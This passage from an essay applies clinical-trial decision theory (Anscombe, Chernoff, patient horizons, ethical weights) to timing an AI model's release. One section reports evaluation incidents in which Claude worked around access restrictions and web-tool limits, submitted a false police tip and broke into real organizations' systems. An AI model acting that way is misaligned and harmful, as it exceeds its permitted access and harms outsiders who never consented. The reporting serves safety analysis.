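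Jobjörnsson and Christensen extend Anscombe's model to cover people outside the trial. For each person in the trial, *q* others receive the standard treatment, B, while it runs. The trial itself is unchanged. The model is asymmetric because the outsiders always wait on B. Early in the trial, the doctors should accept A when the one-sided p-value falls to about

$$r\,\frac{1+2q}{1+q},$$

where *r* is the share of the horizon used, now including the outsiders.

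The balancing argument behind Anscombe's threshold explains this formula. After *n* pairs, *n* people in the trial and 2*nq* people outside it have had treatment B, a total of *n*(1 + 2*q*). If A is better, these people have missed out on the better treatment. If A is worse and the doctors accept it, everyone else in the horizon gets the worse treatment. The expected losses balance when the probability that A is worse equals *n*(1 + 2*q*)/*N*. Since 2*n*(1 + *q*) people have now been treated, this is half the expression above, and the optimal level early in a trial is about twice Anscombe's.

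With nobody outside the trial, *q* is zero and the level is *r*, as before. With one outsider per trial member the level is 1.5*r*, with nine it is 1.9*r*, and it approaches 2*r* as *q* grows. It nearly doubles when *q* is large because half the people treated so far in Anscombe's trial have had the better option by luck, whereas a better candidate has reached almost nobody when almost everyone is still using the current model while they wait.

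This assumes the horizon has a fixed end, so each week of testing takes a week away from the candidate's time in service. Alban, Chick and Forster (2023), in *Value-based clinical trials*, compare this with a fixed pool of later patients, where the same number benefit however long the trial lasts. A 20-year patent has a fixed horizon, while a period of exclusive sales that starts on approval is closer to a fixed pool. With a fixed pool and no discounting of future benefits, deciding later carries no penalty in their model. An AI model whose successor will arrive on a planned date has a fixed horizon.

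Delay also matters when replacing ordinary machine-learning systems. *The Challenger (2025)* considers when to switch to a model that uses a new source of data and improves as the data build up. It is best to switch as soon as another period of improvement would no longer make up for another period without the new model. If *T* is the horizon and α measures how fast the model learns, the best waiting time grows as *T* to the power 1/(1 + α). When α is one half, a horizon eight times as long justifies waiting only four times as long. In a release decision, the candidate stays the same and only the developer's knowledge improves, but waiting still leaves users without the new model for longer.

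### A hundred million users

Suppose a model has 100 million users and the developer expects to replace the candidate 26 weeks after testing begins, so the horizon is 2.6 billion weeks of use. A real team would have to estimate both the number of users and the replacement date, and the date is especially uncertain. The developer recruits 10,000 early-access testers and picks 5,000 at random to get the candidate, while the other 5,000 stay on the current model. That leaves 99,990,000 people outside the test, so *q* is 9,999.

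After one week, *r* is 1/26, or 0.038, and the formula gives a level of 0.077. The developer should release the candidate if its lead has a one-sided p-value of 7.7 percent or less, which requires a lead of at least about 1.43 standard errors. In Anscombe's original setting, the optimal level after using the same share of the horizon would be between 3 and 4 percent.

Suppose the weekly benefit varies between users with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. With 5,000 testers on each model, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1.2 minutes, so the candidate needs a lead of about 1.7 minutes per user per week. At that lead, with a flat prior, the chance that the candidate is the worse model is 7.7 percent.

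That matters less than it seems to, even for a product with 100 million users, because if the candidate is worse, it is worse by only about half a minute a week on average. Over the whole posterior, the expected loss from a mistaken release is 0.04 minutes per user per week, or about one minute over the remaining 25 weeks. Each week of delay loses 1.7 minutes per user on average, so even a perfect test would justify a delay of only about four days. A team that can decide only once a week could reasonably release on slightly weaker evidence, as in a trial that checks its results pair by pair.

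The short service life accounts for much of this leniency. If the candidate stayed in use for five years, one week would be 0.4 percent of the horizon, the level would fall to about 0.8 percent, and the required lead would rise to 2.4 standard errors. The model also assumes that a minute lost matters as much as a minute gained and that, before the test, a large deterioration is as likely as a large improvement. A rare but severe harm would break this symmetry, and a week with 5,000 testers could easily miss it.

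### Dropping the candidate

In the limit of large *q*, stopping early to reject the candidate is never worthwhile. In this setup, another week of testing leaves the waiting users no worse off than rejection would, because they stay on the current model either way, and it might show that a candidate that is behind is actually better. Only the testers who have the candidate would gain from stopping, and they become a negligible share of the total as *q* grows. With 5,000 of these testers in the example, the same balancing argument would allow rejection after one week only at a p-value of about 0.0004 percent, or roughly 4.5 standard errors.

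Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, state a related result for a fixed pool of later patients. The best policy is to test as much as possible if testing is free, benefits to trial patients don't count and future benefits aren't discounted. This is because information cannot, on average, make a decision worse. When they add a cost for each pair of patients, the best policy has a stopping boundary on both sides.

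Testing a weak candidate also takes up staff who could be repairing it or working on the next one, and computing that other projects need. Suppose this costs the developer $2 million a week, and a user's time is worth 50 cents a minute. Saving every user one minute a week is then worth $50 million. If the candidate is more than about 2.6 standard errors behind after the first week, the developer should drop it, because even a second week that settled the question for certain would cost more than its expected benefit. A real second week would leave some uncertainty, so the true cutoff is at a smaller deficit. The losses of the 5,000 people testing the candidate hardly affect this calculation. At a deficit of 3.1 minutes, another week would cost them less than $8,000 in total.

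Chick and colleagues also include a one-time cost of switching, which makes release harder to justify. If each user needs ten minutes to adjust to the new model, that averages 0.4 minutes a week over 25 weeks, so the candidate has to be better by at least that much. Companies that have built products around the current model may need far longer to adjust.

### Testing only the new option

Sometimes the developer already knows how well the current model performs and has no need for a comparison group. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, analyzes the medical version, in which doctors know from long experience that the standard drug succeeds with probability *p*₀. They give the new drug to every patient who arrives, and return to the standard one if the results become bad enough. If that never happens, they use the new drug for the whole horizon. When *n* patients out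 of *N* get the new drug, and its true success rate is *p*, the expected number of successes is

$$Np_0 + n(p-p_0).$$

The doctors therefore want *n* to be large if the new drug is better and small if it is worse. Statisticians call this a one-armed bandit problem, after a gambler deciding when to stop playing a slot machine.

Early on, the doctors should give up on the new drug when the one-sided p-value against it falls to about twice the share of the horizon already used. For example, if the standard drug cures half of all patients and the horizon is 10,000, they should stop after 100 patients if the new drug has cured fewer than about 40 of them.

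Chernoff's model fits an AI release better than the asymmetric model under two conditions. First, the developer has a good record of how the current model performs for the same kinds of users, measured on the same scale of benefit. A log of conversations is probably not enough, because it rarely shows how much time an answer saved. Early-access volunteers may also differ from ordinary users, and the work people bring to a model can change from week to week, so a comparison group is usually worth having. Second, everyone gets the candidate during the test, and the developer can return them to the old model. For example, a company might try a new model in an internal tool, with all its staff using it from the first day.

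If the current model's performance is well known but a comparison group is still needed, Chernoff uses the same solution but replaces the horizon *N* with *N*/2, the number of available pairs.

When users are waiting, the developer can use Chernoff's boundary for rejecting a new drug as the boundary for releasing a new model, because the large-*q* release decision is the same problem in reverse. If the candidate's advantage is δ per week and the developer releases it after *t* of *N* weeks of use, the total benefit is (*N* − *t*)δ, or *N*δ − *t*δ. The developer cannot change *N*δ, so it chooses *t* to maximize −*t*δ. It keeps users on the current model until that model looks worse than the candidate, just as Chernoff's doctors stay with the new drug until it looks worse than the standard one.

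The table applies Chernoff's boundary to the 26-week example, with a flat prior, and compares it with the approximation 2*r*.

| Weeks of testing | Share of horizon used (*r*) | Approximate level (2*r*) | Chernoff's level | Lead in standard errors (Chernoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2.05 |
| 2.6 | 10% | 20% | 14% | 1.08 |
| 6.5 | 25% | 50% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 13 | 50% | 100% | 29% | 0.56 |
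| 19.5 | 75% | – | 36% | 0.36 |
| 23.4 | 90% | – | 42% | 0.20 |

After one week, interpolating between Chernoff's figures gives a level of about 7 percent, close to the formula's 7.7 percent. After three weeks, his figures give about 15 percent and the formula gives 23 percent. The formula is accurate only while almost the whole horizon lies ahead. By six and a half weeks, a developer following it would release a candidate that was exactly tied with the current model, and soon afterwards one that was behind.

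In this model, releasing a candidate that is behind cannot be right, because on the current estimate users lose nothing by waiting and the candidate may still pull ahead. Chernoff's boundary requires a lead until the end, but the required lead shrinks over time. With new testers each week, it is about 0.2 minutes per user per week after 13 weeks.

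## Weighing harm to test participants against benefit to later users

In the example with a hundred million users, the 5,000 people who tried the candidate model hardly affected the decision, because their losses were a tiny part of the total. Many doctors and ethicists reject this way of deciding, because they think a doctor owes good treatment to each patient in a trial, however many others would benefit from the result. An AI agent under test can also harm people who don't know about the test, a problem that drug trials mostly avoid.

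### Who bears the costs

If the candidate is better, waiting users as a group lose by far the most. At the release threshold in that example, a week's delay would lose each of them 1.7 minutes, which no single person would notice, but the total is nearly three million hours.

Early-access users lose time if the candidate is worse. A deficit of three minutes a week each would add up to 250 hours a week across the 5,000 testers. Most of them have volunteered, and many can switch back. But people in an A/B test, where a company gives different versions to different users, have often agreed only to the company's general terms of service.

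For red-teamers and content reviewers, the harm comes from the work itself. They may spend their days reading descriptions of violence or abuse, and whether the candidate is better than the current model makes little difference to them. The nearest precedent is social media moderation. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress and other conditions. A settlement doesn't show how common such illness is, and moderators see footage of real events while red-teamers often work with text, so a developer can't assume that both jobs cause harm at the same rate.

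### Outsiders

The harm to outsiders is better documented. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

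In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. They first learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, nearly 12 weeks later.

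Anthropic had already suspended internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, and it then did so for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is to last until the company confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop this kind of behavior, as Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Many of the tasks had been ambiguous or impossible, and Anthropic has found that models given an impossible task sometimes pursue it in unwanted ways.

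Earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. In the worst case, it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published malicious software as part of the exercise, and the software ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

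The company's search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, which happened in January and became known in August. A much wider search, starting from 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The July search found break-ins in six of its 141,000 runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the July search counted only break-ins, and neither is a typical rate that a developer could plan with.

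Anscombe's sum doesn't count these people. They are not patients during the trial or after it, and the harm to them doesn't depend on which model turns out to be better. A developer could add their losses as a separate term, but only if it knew about them in time. Anyone who did that calculation in the spring of 2026 would have entered zero for the January break-in because they didn't yet know about it.

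### Individual and collective ethics

In 1971 the French statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz gave the two sides of the medical dispute their usual names, collective ethics and individual ethics. Under collective ethics, doctors choose the policy that does the most good for all patients, present and future. Under individual ethics, they give each patient whatever looks best for that patient on the evidence so far. In a 2005 history of the two terms, Heilig and Weijer criticized the way statisticians had used them.

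Strict individual ethics allows almost no trials. Once one treatment does better in the first pair of patients, a doctor with no other reason to prefer either must give that treatment to everyone else. In the earlier example with 20 patients, there would then be a 1 in 4 chance that the other 18 all got the worse treatment.

Benjamin Freedman proposed a less demanding standard in 1987. He distinguished theoretical equipoise, in which the evidence is exactly balanced, from clinical equipoise, in which experts disagree about which treatment is better. A single result can upset an exact balance, but a disagreement among experts usually lasts until a trial produces convincing evidence. Freedman argued that doctors may randomize patients as long as clinical equipoise holds, because nobody in the trial gets a treatment that the profession as a whole considers inferior.

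Anscombe's approach conflicts with this standard less often than one might expect. Armitage recalled that Peto and Haybittle considered it premature to stop before the difference reached about three standard errors. If experts stop disagreeing at roughly that point, the optimal rule continues past the end of equipoise only while the trial has used less than about 0.1 percent of its horizon. After that, it stops while many experts would still have doubts.

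In the AI example, the developer releases the candidate after one week even if it is only about 1.4 standard errors ahead, so testers don't stay on the current model long after the evidence starts to favor the candidate. But the sum gives so little weight to 5,000 testers that a developer who followed it and had no other costs would keep them on a candidate that was three or four standard errors behind, which would be wrong by Freedman's standard.

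Equipoise is also harder to establish for an unreleased model, because only the developer's staff and the evaluators and partners it has chosen have seen the evidence. Even in medicine, experts may disagree about how much evidence is enough. Armitage pointed out that investigators with different prior views might want to stop the same trial at different times.

A good argument for counting everyone equally is that someone who didn't know whether they would fall ill during the trial or after it would want the rule with the lowest average loss, which is the one Anscombe was looking for. The argument works fairly well for patients, since the date of an illness is mostly luck, and for early-access users, who will probably use the released model. It doesn't work for the Philadelphia police or the company whose database Claude entered, because they bear a risk from the test whether or not they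 use the product.

Consent is also easier to obtain from participants than from outsiders, such as the owner of a randomly selected website, who never gets the chance to refuse. A tester can agree to try an unfinished model, and a reviewer can agree to read disturbing material for pay, though the agreement means less if they would lose their job by refusing. Consent also needs renewing as the evidence changes, because someone who joined when the two models looked equal may not want to stay once the candidate is clearly behind.

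### Counting participants' losses more heavily

One way to protect participants within Anscombe's model is to count each of their losses *w* times. For a true difference of δ and a trial of *n* pairs, the expected regret becomes

$$w\,n|\delta| + (N-2n)\,|\delta|\times P(\text{wrong choice}).$$

Early in the trial, 2*n* is tiny compared with *N*, so this is close to

$$w\left[\,n|\delta| + \frac{N}{w}\,|\delta|\times P(\text{wrong choice})\right].$$

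The *w* outside the brackets multiplies everything, so it does not affect which rule is best. The expression inside the brackets is the regret for an ordinary trial with a horizon of *N*/*w*. A trial that has used a share *r* of the real horizon has used *wr* of this shorter one. Since the optimal level early in a trial roughly equals the share used, the weight raises it from *r* to about *wr*, and the doctors stop on weaker evidence.

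We can check this exactly for the trial with 20 patients. If each loss during testing counts twice, stopping after the first pair gives an expected loss of 2 + 18 × ¼ = 6.5. If the doctors continue, the leader wins again with probability 0.625, and stopping then gives an expected loss of 4 + 16 × 0.1 = 5.6. Otherwise the treatments are level, and the best option is to test one more pair and stop, with an expected loss of 6 + 14 × ¼ = 9.5. Continuing therefore gives an average loss of 7.06, which is more than 6.5, so the doctors should stop after one pair. The same rule is best for a trial with ten patients and no extra weight, as expected from the scaling argument.

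With the weight, about two fewer patients get the worse treatment during the trial (an average of 1.0 instead of 3.1), but about three more get it afterwards (4.5 instead of 1.4). The weight also means stopping as soon as one treatment is ahead, which is what strict individual ethics requires here.

The weight has less effect on longer trials. In the example with a million patients, a weight of five lowers the required lead after 10,000 patients from 2.33 standard errors to about 1.7. If one treatment is better by one point on the symptom scale, the trial typically ends after about 1,050 pairs instead of 1,500. The chance that the leading treatment is the worse one when the trial ends rises from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent.

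Giving extra weight to harm to trial patients is unlikely to satisfy anyone who believes that doctors may not sacrifice one patient for others, because a large enough number of later patients can always cancel out the weight. Doubling both the weight and the number of later patients does not change the early threshold. Stopping early can also leave a question that nobody can settle later. Armitage noted that doctors may find it hard to arrange another trial after an inconclusive one, since it would mean giving more patients a treatment that already looks worse.

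Another way to protect participants is a "play-the-winner" trial, which gives more patients the treatment that seems to be ahead. Armitage was doubtful about this too, because the estimate of the difference between the treatments becomes less precise when so few patients get the other one.

### Ethical costs and caps

Critics often complained that Anscombe's model neglected ethics. According to Jobjörnsson and Christensen, this was why Chernoff and Petkau added ethical costs to it in 1985. Such a cost could apply to each participant who gets the treatment that is behind at the time, in proportion to the current lead. Close to the stopping boundary, the current lead almost equals the expected size of the true difference, so a cost of γ times the lead would have nearly the same effect as a weight of 1 + γ.

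A flat charge for each week of testing makes more sense for harms that don't depend on which model is better, such as a reviewer's distress or the risk to outsiders. Each week then has to be worth at least that charge, even if the two models are equally good. The charge is hard to set, however. A developer might be able to price an hour of a reviewer's time, but would struggle to price a small chance of a break-in at a hospital.

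In 1987, Petkau solved the problem under a different restriction, which required the trial to stop before it reached a fixed fraction of the horizon. Such a cap mostly affects trials in which the treatments are similar. In the million-patient example, a cap of 1 percent limits the trial to 5,000 pairs. If one treatment is a full point better, the trial usually ends well before that. If the difference is only a tenth of a point, the trial would need around 45,000 pairs without the cap. With the cap, the doctors choose the worse treatment about 31 percent of the time, but later patients lose an average of only 0.03 points each, compared with a standard deviation of 10 in patients' scores.

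A cap therefore sacrifices fairly little if only an average difference in benefit is at stake. Participants can also understand a promised cap more easily than a weight in a formula.

### When nearly everyone is waiting

With *q* people on the current model outside the test for each participant, the balancing argument gives an early release level of about

$$r\,\frac{w+2q}{1+q}.$$

This is Jobjörnsson and Christensen's formula with *w* + 2*q* in place of 1 + 2*q*, because only the testers' losses count *w* times. If *q* is large, the weight has almost no effect.

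The table compares Anscombe's trial after 1 percent of the horizon with the AI example after one week, where *q* is 9,999. The figures for weights above 1 in Anscombe's trial come from treating the horizon as *N*/*w*. The highest weights have no figure because that approximation fails when *wr* is no longer small.

| Weight on participants (*w*) | Level in Anscombe's trial | Lead in Anscombe's trial | Level in AI example | Lead in AI example |
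|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 7.7% | 1.43 |
| 5 | 4.3% | 1.72 | 7.7% | 1.43 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 1.44 | 7.7% | 1.43 |
| 100 | – | – | 7.7% | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 8.1% | 1.40 |

A weight of ten makes a large difference in Anscombe's trial, but in the AI example even a weight of 1,000 lowers the required lead by only 0.03 standard errors. The developer then releases the candidate to everyone slightly sooner, an effect that few critics would have in mind.

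The weight has more effect on when to drop a candidate that is behind, because the candidate is then harming only the testers who use it. Without a weight or running costs, the candidate could be rejected after one week only if it was about 4.5 standard errors behind. A weight of 100 reduces this threshold to 3.4, and a weight of 1,000 reduces it to 2.7. But staff and computing costs of $2 million a week alone justified dropping the candidate at about 2.6 standard errors, so the weight would have to be above 1,000 for harm to testers to determine the threshold.

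A flat ethical cost has a slightly larger effect. Suppose the developer counts $200 of harm per week for each of the 10,000 testers, which adds $2 million a week. It should then drop the candidate at about 2.4 standard errors behind instead of about 2.6. The release threshold barely changes, because delaying a candidate at that threshold by a week already costs users about $85 million, if their time is worth 50 cents a minute.

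Capping testing at a share of the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A limit of 10 percent would end testing after 2.6 weeks, which mainly helps the waiting users. The developer could still put a million people in the test, or let an agent act freely on the internet for the whole period. The sum even favors recruiting more testers, because they add information that benefits a hundred million people.

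Limits are more useful when they apply directly to what can hurt someone. A developer can set the number of testers, the hours a reviewer spends on disturbing material, and the deficit at which every tester goes back to the current model. These limits reduce the information from the test, but often not by much. Halving the number of testers in the example raises the standard error from 1.2 to 1.7 minutes a week, and the lead required for release from 1.7 to 2.4 minutes. Letting testers switch back whenever they like also protects them, but the people who leave are probably those who were doing worst, and the developer has to allow for that.

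The limits have to be stricter for outsiders, who can't consent. The developer should keep agents away from real systems unless the systems' owners have agreed to take part. Some precautions take almost no effort. Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet in the July incidents if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise. It also said that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

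Cutting off the internet altogether makes a test less realistic, because a model that will work on the web after release may behave differently in a sealed copy of it. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that loss of realism against the risk. A developer should accept the less realistic test and the extra uncertainty about the candidate until it can show that its monitoring stops an agent in time.

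## Estimating how much use the release will get

The example with a hundred million users assumed a horizon of 26 weeks. A doctor planning a trial can usually estimate the horizon instead. Colton suggested multiplying the number of new cases per year by the number of years until another treatment is ready for testing. If a cancer has 2,000 new cases a year and the next drug is about five years away, the horizon is 10,000 patients. Neither number is exact, but both change slowly. The number of new cases doesn't depend on how good the drug is, and the next drug has to go through years of earlier trials that other doctors can follow.

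A developer has much less information, partly because people choose whether to use a model. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying subscribers could keep the old one, GPT-5.3, for another three months. When the company removed GPT-4o, some users petitioned to bring it back. Other companies build products on a model through its API, the interface for outside software, and they decide when to switch. The developer can count the requests these companies send but often can't tell whether they serve one programmer or a thousand patients.

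The release date of the next model is also uncertain, and the developer doesn't fully control it. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) says that the US administration had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. A competitor can shorten the horizon by drawing users away or by pushing the developer to release its next model sooner.

The release also affects people who never use the model but read emails or depend on code that it writes. The outcome of each week of use can include their gains and losses, so adding these people to *N* as well would count those effects twice.

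When nearly everyone is waiting, the number of users cancels out of the release threshold, which depends on the share of the horizon used, *r*. After one week of a 26-week horizon, *r* is 1/26 whether the model has ten million users or a hundred million. The number does matter when the developer compares users' gains with fixed costs, such as staff and computing. Growth in use also affects the threshold. If use climbed steadily from 100 million to 300 million people over the 26 weeks, the first week would be only 2 percent of the horizon instead of 3.8 percent, and the threshold would fall from 7.7 percent to about 4 percent.

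### How long models stay in service

Past models give some idea of how long the next one will last. The table uses retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's API schedule and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT. It also uses dates from Google's API changelog and list of model versions. The start dates for the first two Claude models come from Anthropic's *Release Notes*. An asterisk marks a start date taken from the model's dated API name. For those two Claude models, the date in the name is five and eight days before the release, so the error in the asterisked dates is probably small.

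| Model | Service | Start | End | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | API | Feb 24, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | API | May 22, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | Aug 5, 2025* | Aug 5, 2026 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | Sep 29, 2025* | Nov 30, 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | API | Apr 14, 2025* | Jan 14, 2027 | 91 |
| o3 | API | Apr 16, 2025* | Dec 11, 2026 | 86 |
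| GPT-5 | API | Aug 7, 2025* | Dec 11, 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | Aug 7, 2025* | Feb 13, 2026 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | API | Nov 13, 2025* | Apr 1, 2027 | 72 |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | Nov 13, 2025* | Mar 11, 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | API | Feb 5, 2025 | Jun 1, 2026 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | API | Nov 18, 2025 | Mar 9, 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | API | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 8 |

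A model can stay available much longer in one service than in another. GPT-5.1 lasted 17 weeks in ChatGPT but will have lasted 72 in the API. API customers lost GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, as users noted in a thread on OpenAI's forum, but paying ChatGPT users could still select it in May 2026. Models usually last longer in the API, partly because customers get notice before a model is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models.

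Most people have usually stopped using a model long before its retirement date. OpenAI described the models it was retiring from ChatGPT in May 2026 as having "limited usage". For people who use the default model, the next model's release date is a better guide to how long they will use the current one. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, according to its *Release notes*, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, according to its platform's *Release notes*. GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 after about seven weeks, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026), and GPT-5.6 came eleven weeks after that. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7 Flash.

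A developer can combine the two kinds of user by adding up their weeks of use. Suppose 80 million people use the default model in a chat app and will move to its successor after 10 weeks, while 20 million use products built on the API that will keep the model for 60 weeks. The horizon is 800 million plus 1.2 billion, or 2 billion weeks of use. Chat users account for only 40 percent of it, although they are 80 percent of the people. A week of testing delays 100 million weeks of use, or 5 percent of the total, the same share as for a single group with a horizon of 20 weeks.

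### How much an error in N matters

Statisticians in the 1970s disagreed about how much the patient horizon matters. Upton and Lee (1976), in *Importance of Patient Horizon in Sequential-Analysis of Binomial Clinical-Trials*, compared two ways of allocating patients to treatments, one of them play-the-winner. They found that misjudging or ignoring the horizon affected how many patients got the worse treatment much more than the choice of allocation method did. Begg and Mehta (1979), in *Sequential-Analysis of Comparative Clinical-Trials*, argued that the horizon has less influence on the length of a trial than others had suggested.

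Suppose 10,000 patients have taken part in a trial, and the doctors don't know whether the horizon is one million, ten million or a hundred million. For each horizon, the table shows the early level for stopping, which is roughly the share of the horizon used, and the lead this requires. It also shows how long the trial typically lasts in the symptom-score example if one treatment is better by one point. The last column applies Begg and Mehta's stopping rule to the same 10,000 patients.

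| Horizon | Level | Lead in standard errors | Typical length | Lead under Begg and Mehta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 2.33 | 1,500 pairs | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 3.09 | 2,200 pairs | 2.0 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 3.72 | 3,000 pairs | 2.6 |

Begg and Mehta have a point about length. A horizon a hundred times longer only doubles the trial, so if doctors misjudge the horizon by a factor of two or three, the trial's length will not be far off. But the length also roughly doubles under Begg and Mehta's own rule. With a one-point difference, their rule would typically stop after about 730 pairs for the shortest horizon and 1,600 for the longest. The horizon adds fewer patients under their rule mainly because its trials are shorter to begin with, and Chernoff and Petkau had found those trials much too short.

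A wrong estimate of the number of patients affects their outcomes as well as the length of the trial. Suppose the leading treatment is 2.33 standard errors ahead after 10,000 patients. If the doctors assume a million patients when there are a hundred million, they stop, and later patients can expect to lose about 68,000 points in total from a possible wrong choice. If the doctors assume a hundred million when there are only a million, they typically test about another 6,300 pairs. The extra testing loses about 2,900 points and can save at most 670.

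Underestimating the horizon therefore does more total harm than overestimating it, because the mistake matters most when many people could be harmed. Doctors who think the two horizons equally likely should plan for the average, about 50 million, which requires a lead of about 3.5 standard errors. Planning for ten million, which is ten times the smaller horizon and a tenth of the larger, would give too little weight to the larger population.

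For an AI release the plausible range is narrower, but it still noticeably affects the decision. After one week of testing, Chernoff's boundary for waiting users requires a lead of 1.08 standard errors if the horizon is 10 weeks and 2.05 if it is 100 weeks. In the earlier example, these leads are about 1.3 and 2.5 minutes per user per week. A developer whose model will last ten weeks in a chat app and nearly two years in the API could reasonably release it in the app first.

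### Allowing for an uncertain horizon

Jobjörnsson and Christensen treat the horizon as a random quantity, the moment when a new treatment arrives and makes both of the old ones obsolete. In Anscombe's model, a decision after *t* patients affects the other *N* − *t*. They replace this number with the expected remaining use,

$$f(t) = E\big[\max(N-t,\,0)\big].$$

This averages over every date on which the successor might come, counting the remaining time as zero if it has already come. At the start, *f* equals the average horizon. It then falls at a rate equal to the probability that the successor hasn't arrived yet. This probability is close to one early on, so for a short test the developer needs only the average. Suppose the next model has a 50 percent chance of coming in 10 weeks, a 30 percent chance of coming in 26 and a 20 percent chance of coming in 70. The developer should start with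 the average horizon, about 27 weeks, rather than the most likely one, 10 weeks.

The shape of the distribution matters in longer tests. Jobjörnsson and Christensen work out two cases.

- With an exponential distribution, the successor is equally likely to arrive in any week, however long people have been waiting for it. If the average is 26 weeks and nothing has arrived after ten, the expected wait is still 26 weeks. The expected remaining use is *f*(*t*) = *E*[*N*] e^(−*t*/*E*[*N*]).
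- With a Lomax distribution, which has a longer tail, a delay suggests more delay to come. Writing *r* for *t*/*E*[*N*] and ω for the number that sets the weight of the tail, *f* is *E*[*N*] (1 + *r*/(ω − 1))^(1−ω). If ω is 3 and the average is 26 weeks, the expected wait after ten weeks with no successor has grown to 31.

A fixed 26-week horizon would have 16 weeks left at that point. The Lomax distribution probably describes a troubled training run better. The fixed date suits a successor that is already finished and scheduled, and the exponential distribution suits a developer who is mostly worried about what competitors will do.

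The exponential case has a simple solution if nearly everyone is waiting and the developer knows the size of the difference between the models but not which is better. This prior is very restrictive, but it shows what the answer depends on. Let δ₀ be the size of the true difference in standard errors, for a test run at the same rate over the whole expected horizon. Let *S* be the standardized sum of the results so far, which is the lead in standard errors times √*r*. If the two models were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds that the candidate is better are now e^(2δ₀*S*).

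A developer who waits for *S* to reach some value *x* will be more confident at release but will have less use left to benefit from it. Apart from a constant, the expected gain is

$$\sinh(\delta_0 x)\; e^{-x\sqrt{\delta_0^2+2}}.$$

The first factor grows with the confidence at release, and the second shrinks with the time it takes to get there. The product is largest at

$$x = \frac{\operatorname{asinh}(\delta_0/\sqrt{2})}{\delta_0},$$

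and the developer should release the candidate when *S* reaches this value. At that point, the probability that the candidate is better is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\delta_0}{\sqrt{\delta_0^2+2}}\right).$$

This comes to about 79 percent when δ₀ is 1 and 99.5 percent when δ₀ is 10. The required probability is higher when δ₀ is large because the test can then reach high certainty quickly. If δ₀ is 10 and the candidate is better, the test usually reaches 99.5 percent after about 3 percent of the expected horizon. If δ₀ is 1, reaching even 79 percent takes about two thirds of the horizon. In Anscombe's original setting, where nobody waits on the current model, the required probability at δ₀ = 1 is slightly higher, about 83 percent.

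In the AI example, one week of testing gives a standard error of 1.2 minutes. Suppose the two models differ by exactly one minute a week, the expected horizon is 26 weeks and the developer brings in new testers each week. Then δ₀ is √26/1.2, or about 4.2, and the developer should be about 97 percent sure before releasing. To apply this rule, the developer adds up the candidate's average lead from each week and releases when the total reaches 2.6 minutes, whether that takes one week with a lead of 2.6 or two weeks that average 1.3.

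With an exponential horizon, the required probability stays the same throughout the test because the horizon's expected remaining length never shrinks. With a fixed horizon, the developer accepts weaker and weaker evidence as the end approaches. If the developer assumes a firm date for the next model and that date slips, it may have lowered its standard too early.

Jobjörnsson and Christensen also solve one case with a normal prior and a Lomax horizon, where the rule is to stop at a fixed number of posterior standard deviations, however long the trial has run. The number is about 2.5 if the prior is worth 1 percent of the expected horizon. That is close to what many doctors already do, but the assumptions behind it are odd. About half the time, the next treatment would arrive before 1 percent of the average horizon had passed, and a few extremely long horizons would make up most of the average.

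In all these cases, nobody learns anything about the horizon during the test except whether the successor has arrived. In practice, a developer knows far more, including how its next training run is going and what competitors have announced. It should recalculate *f* when it gets such news, as long as the news is unrelated to the candidate's results.

### When a better model lasts longer

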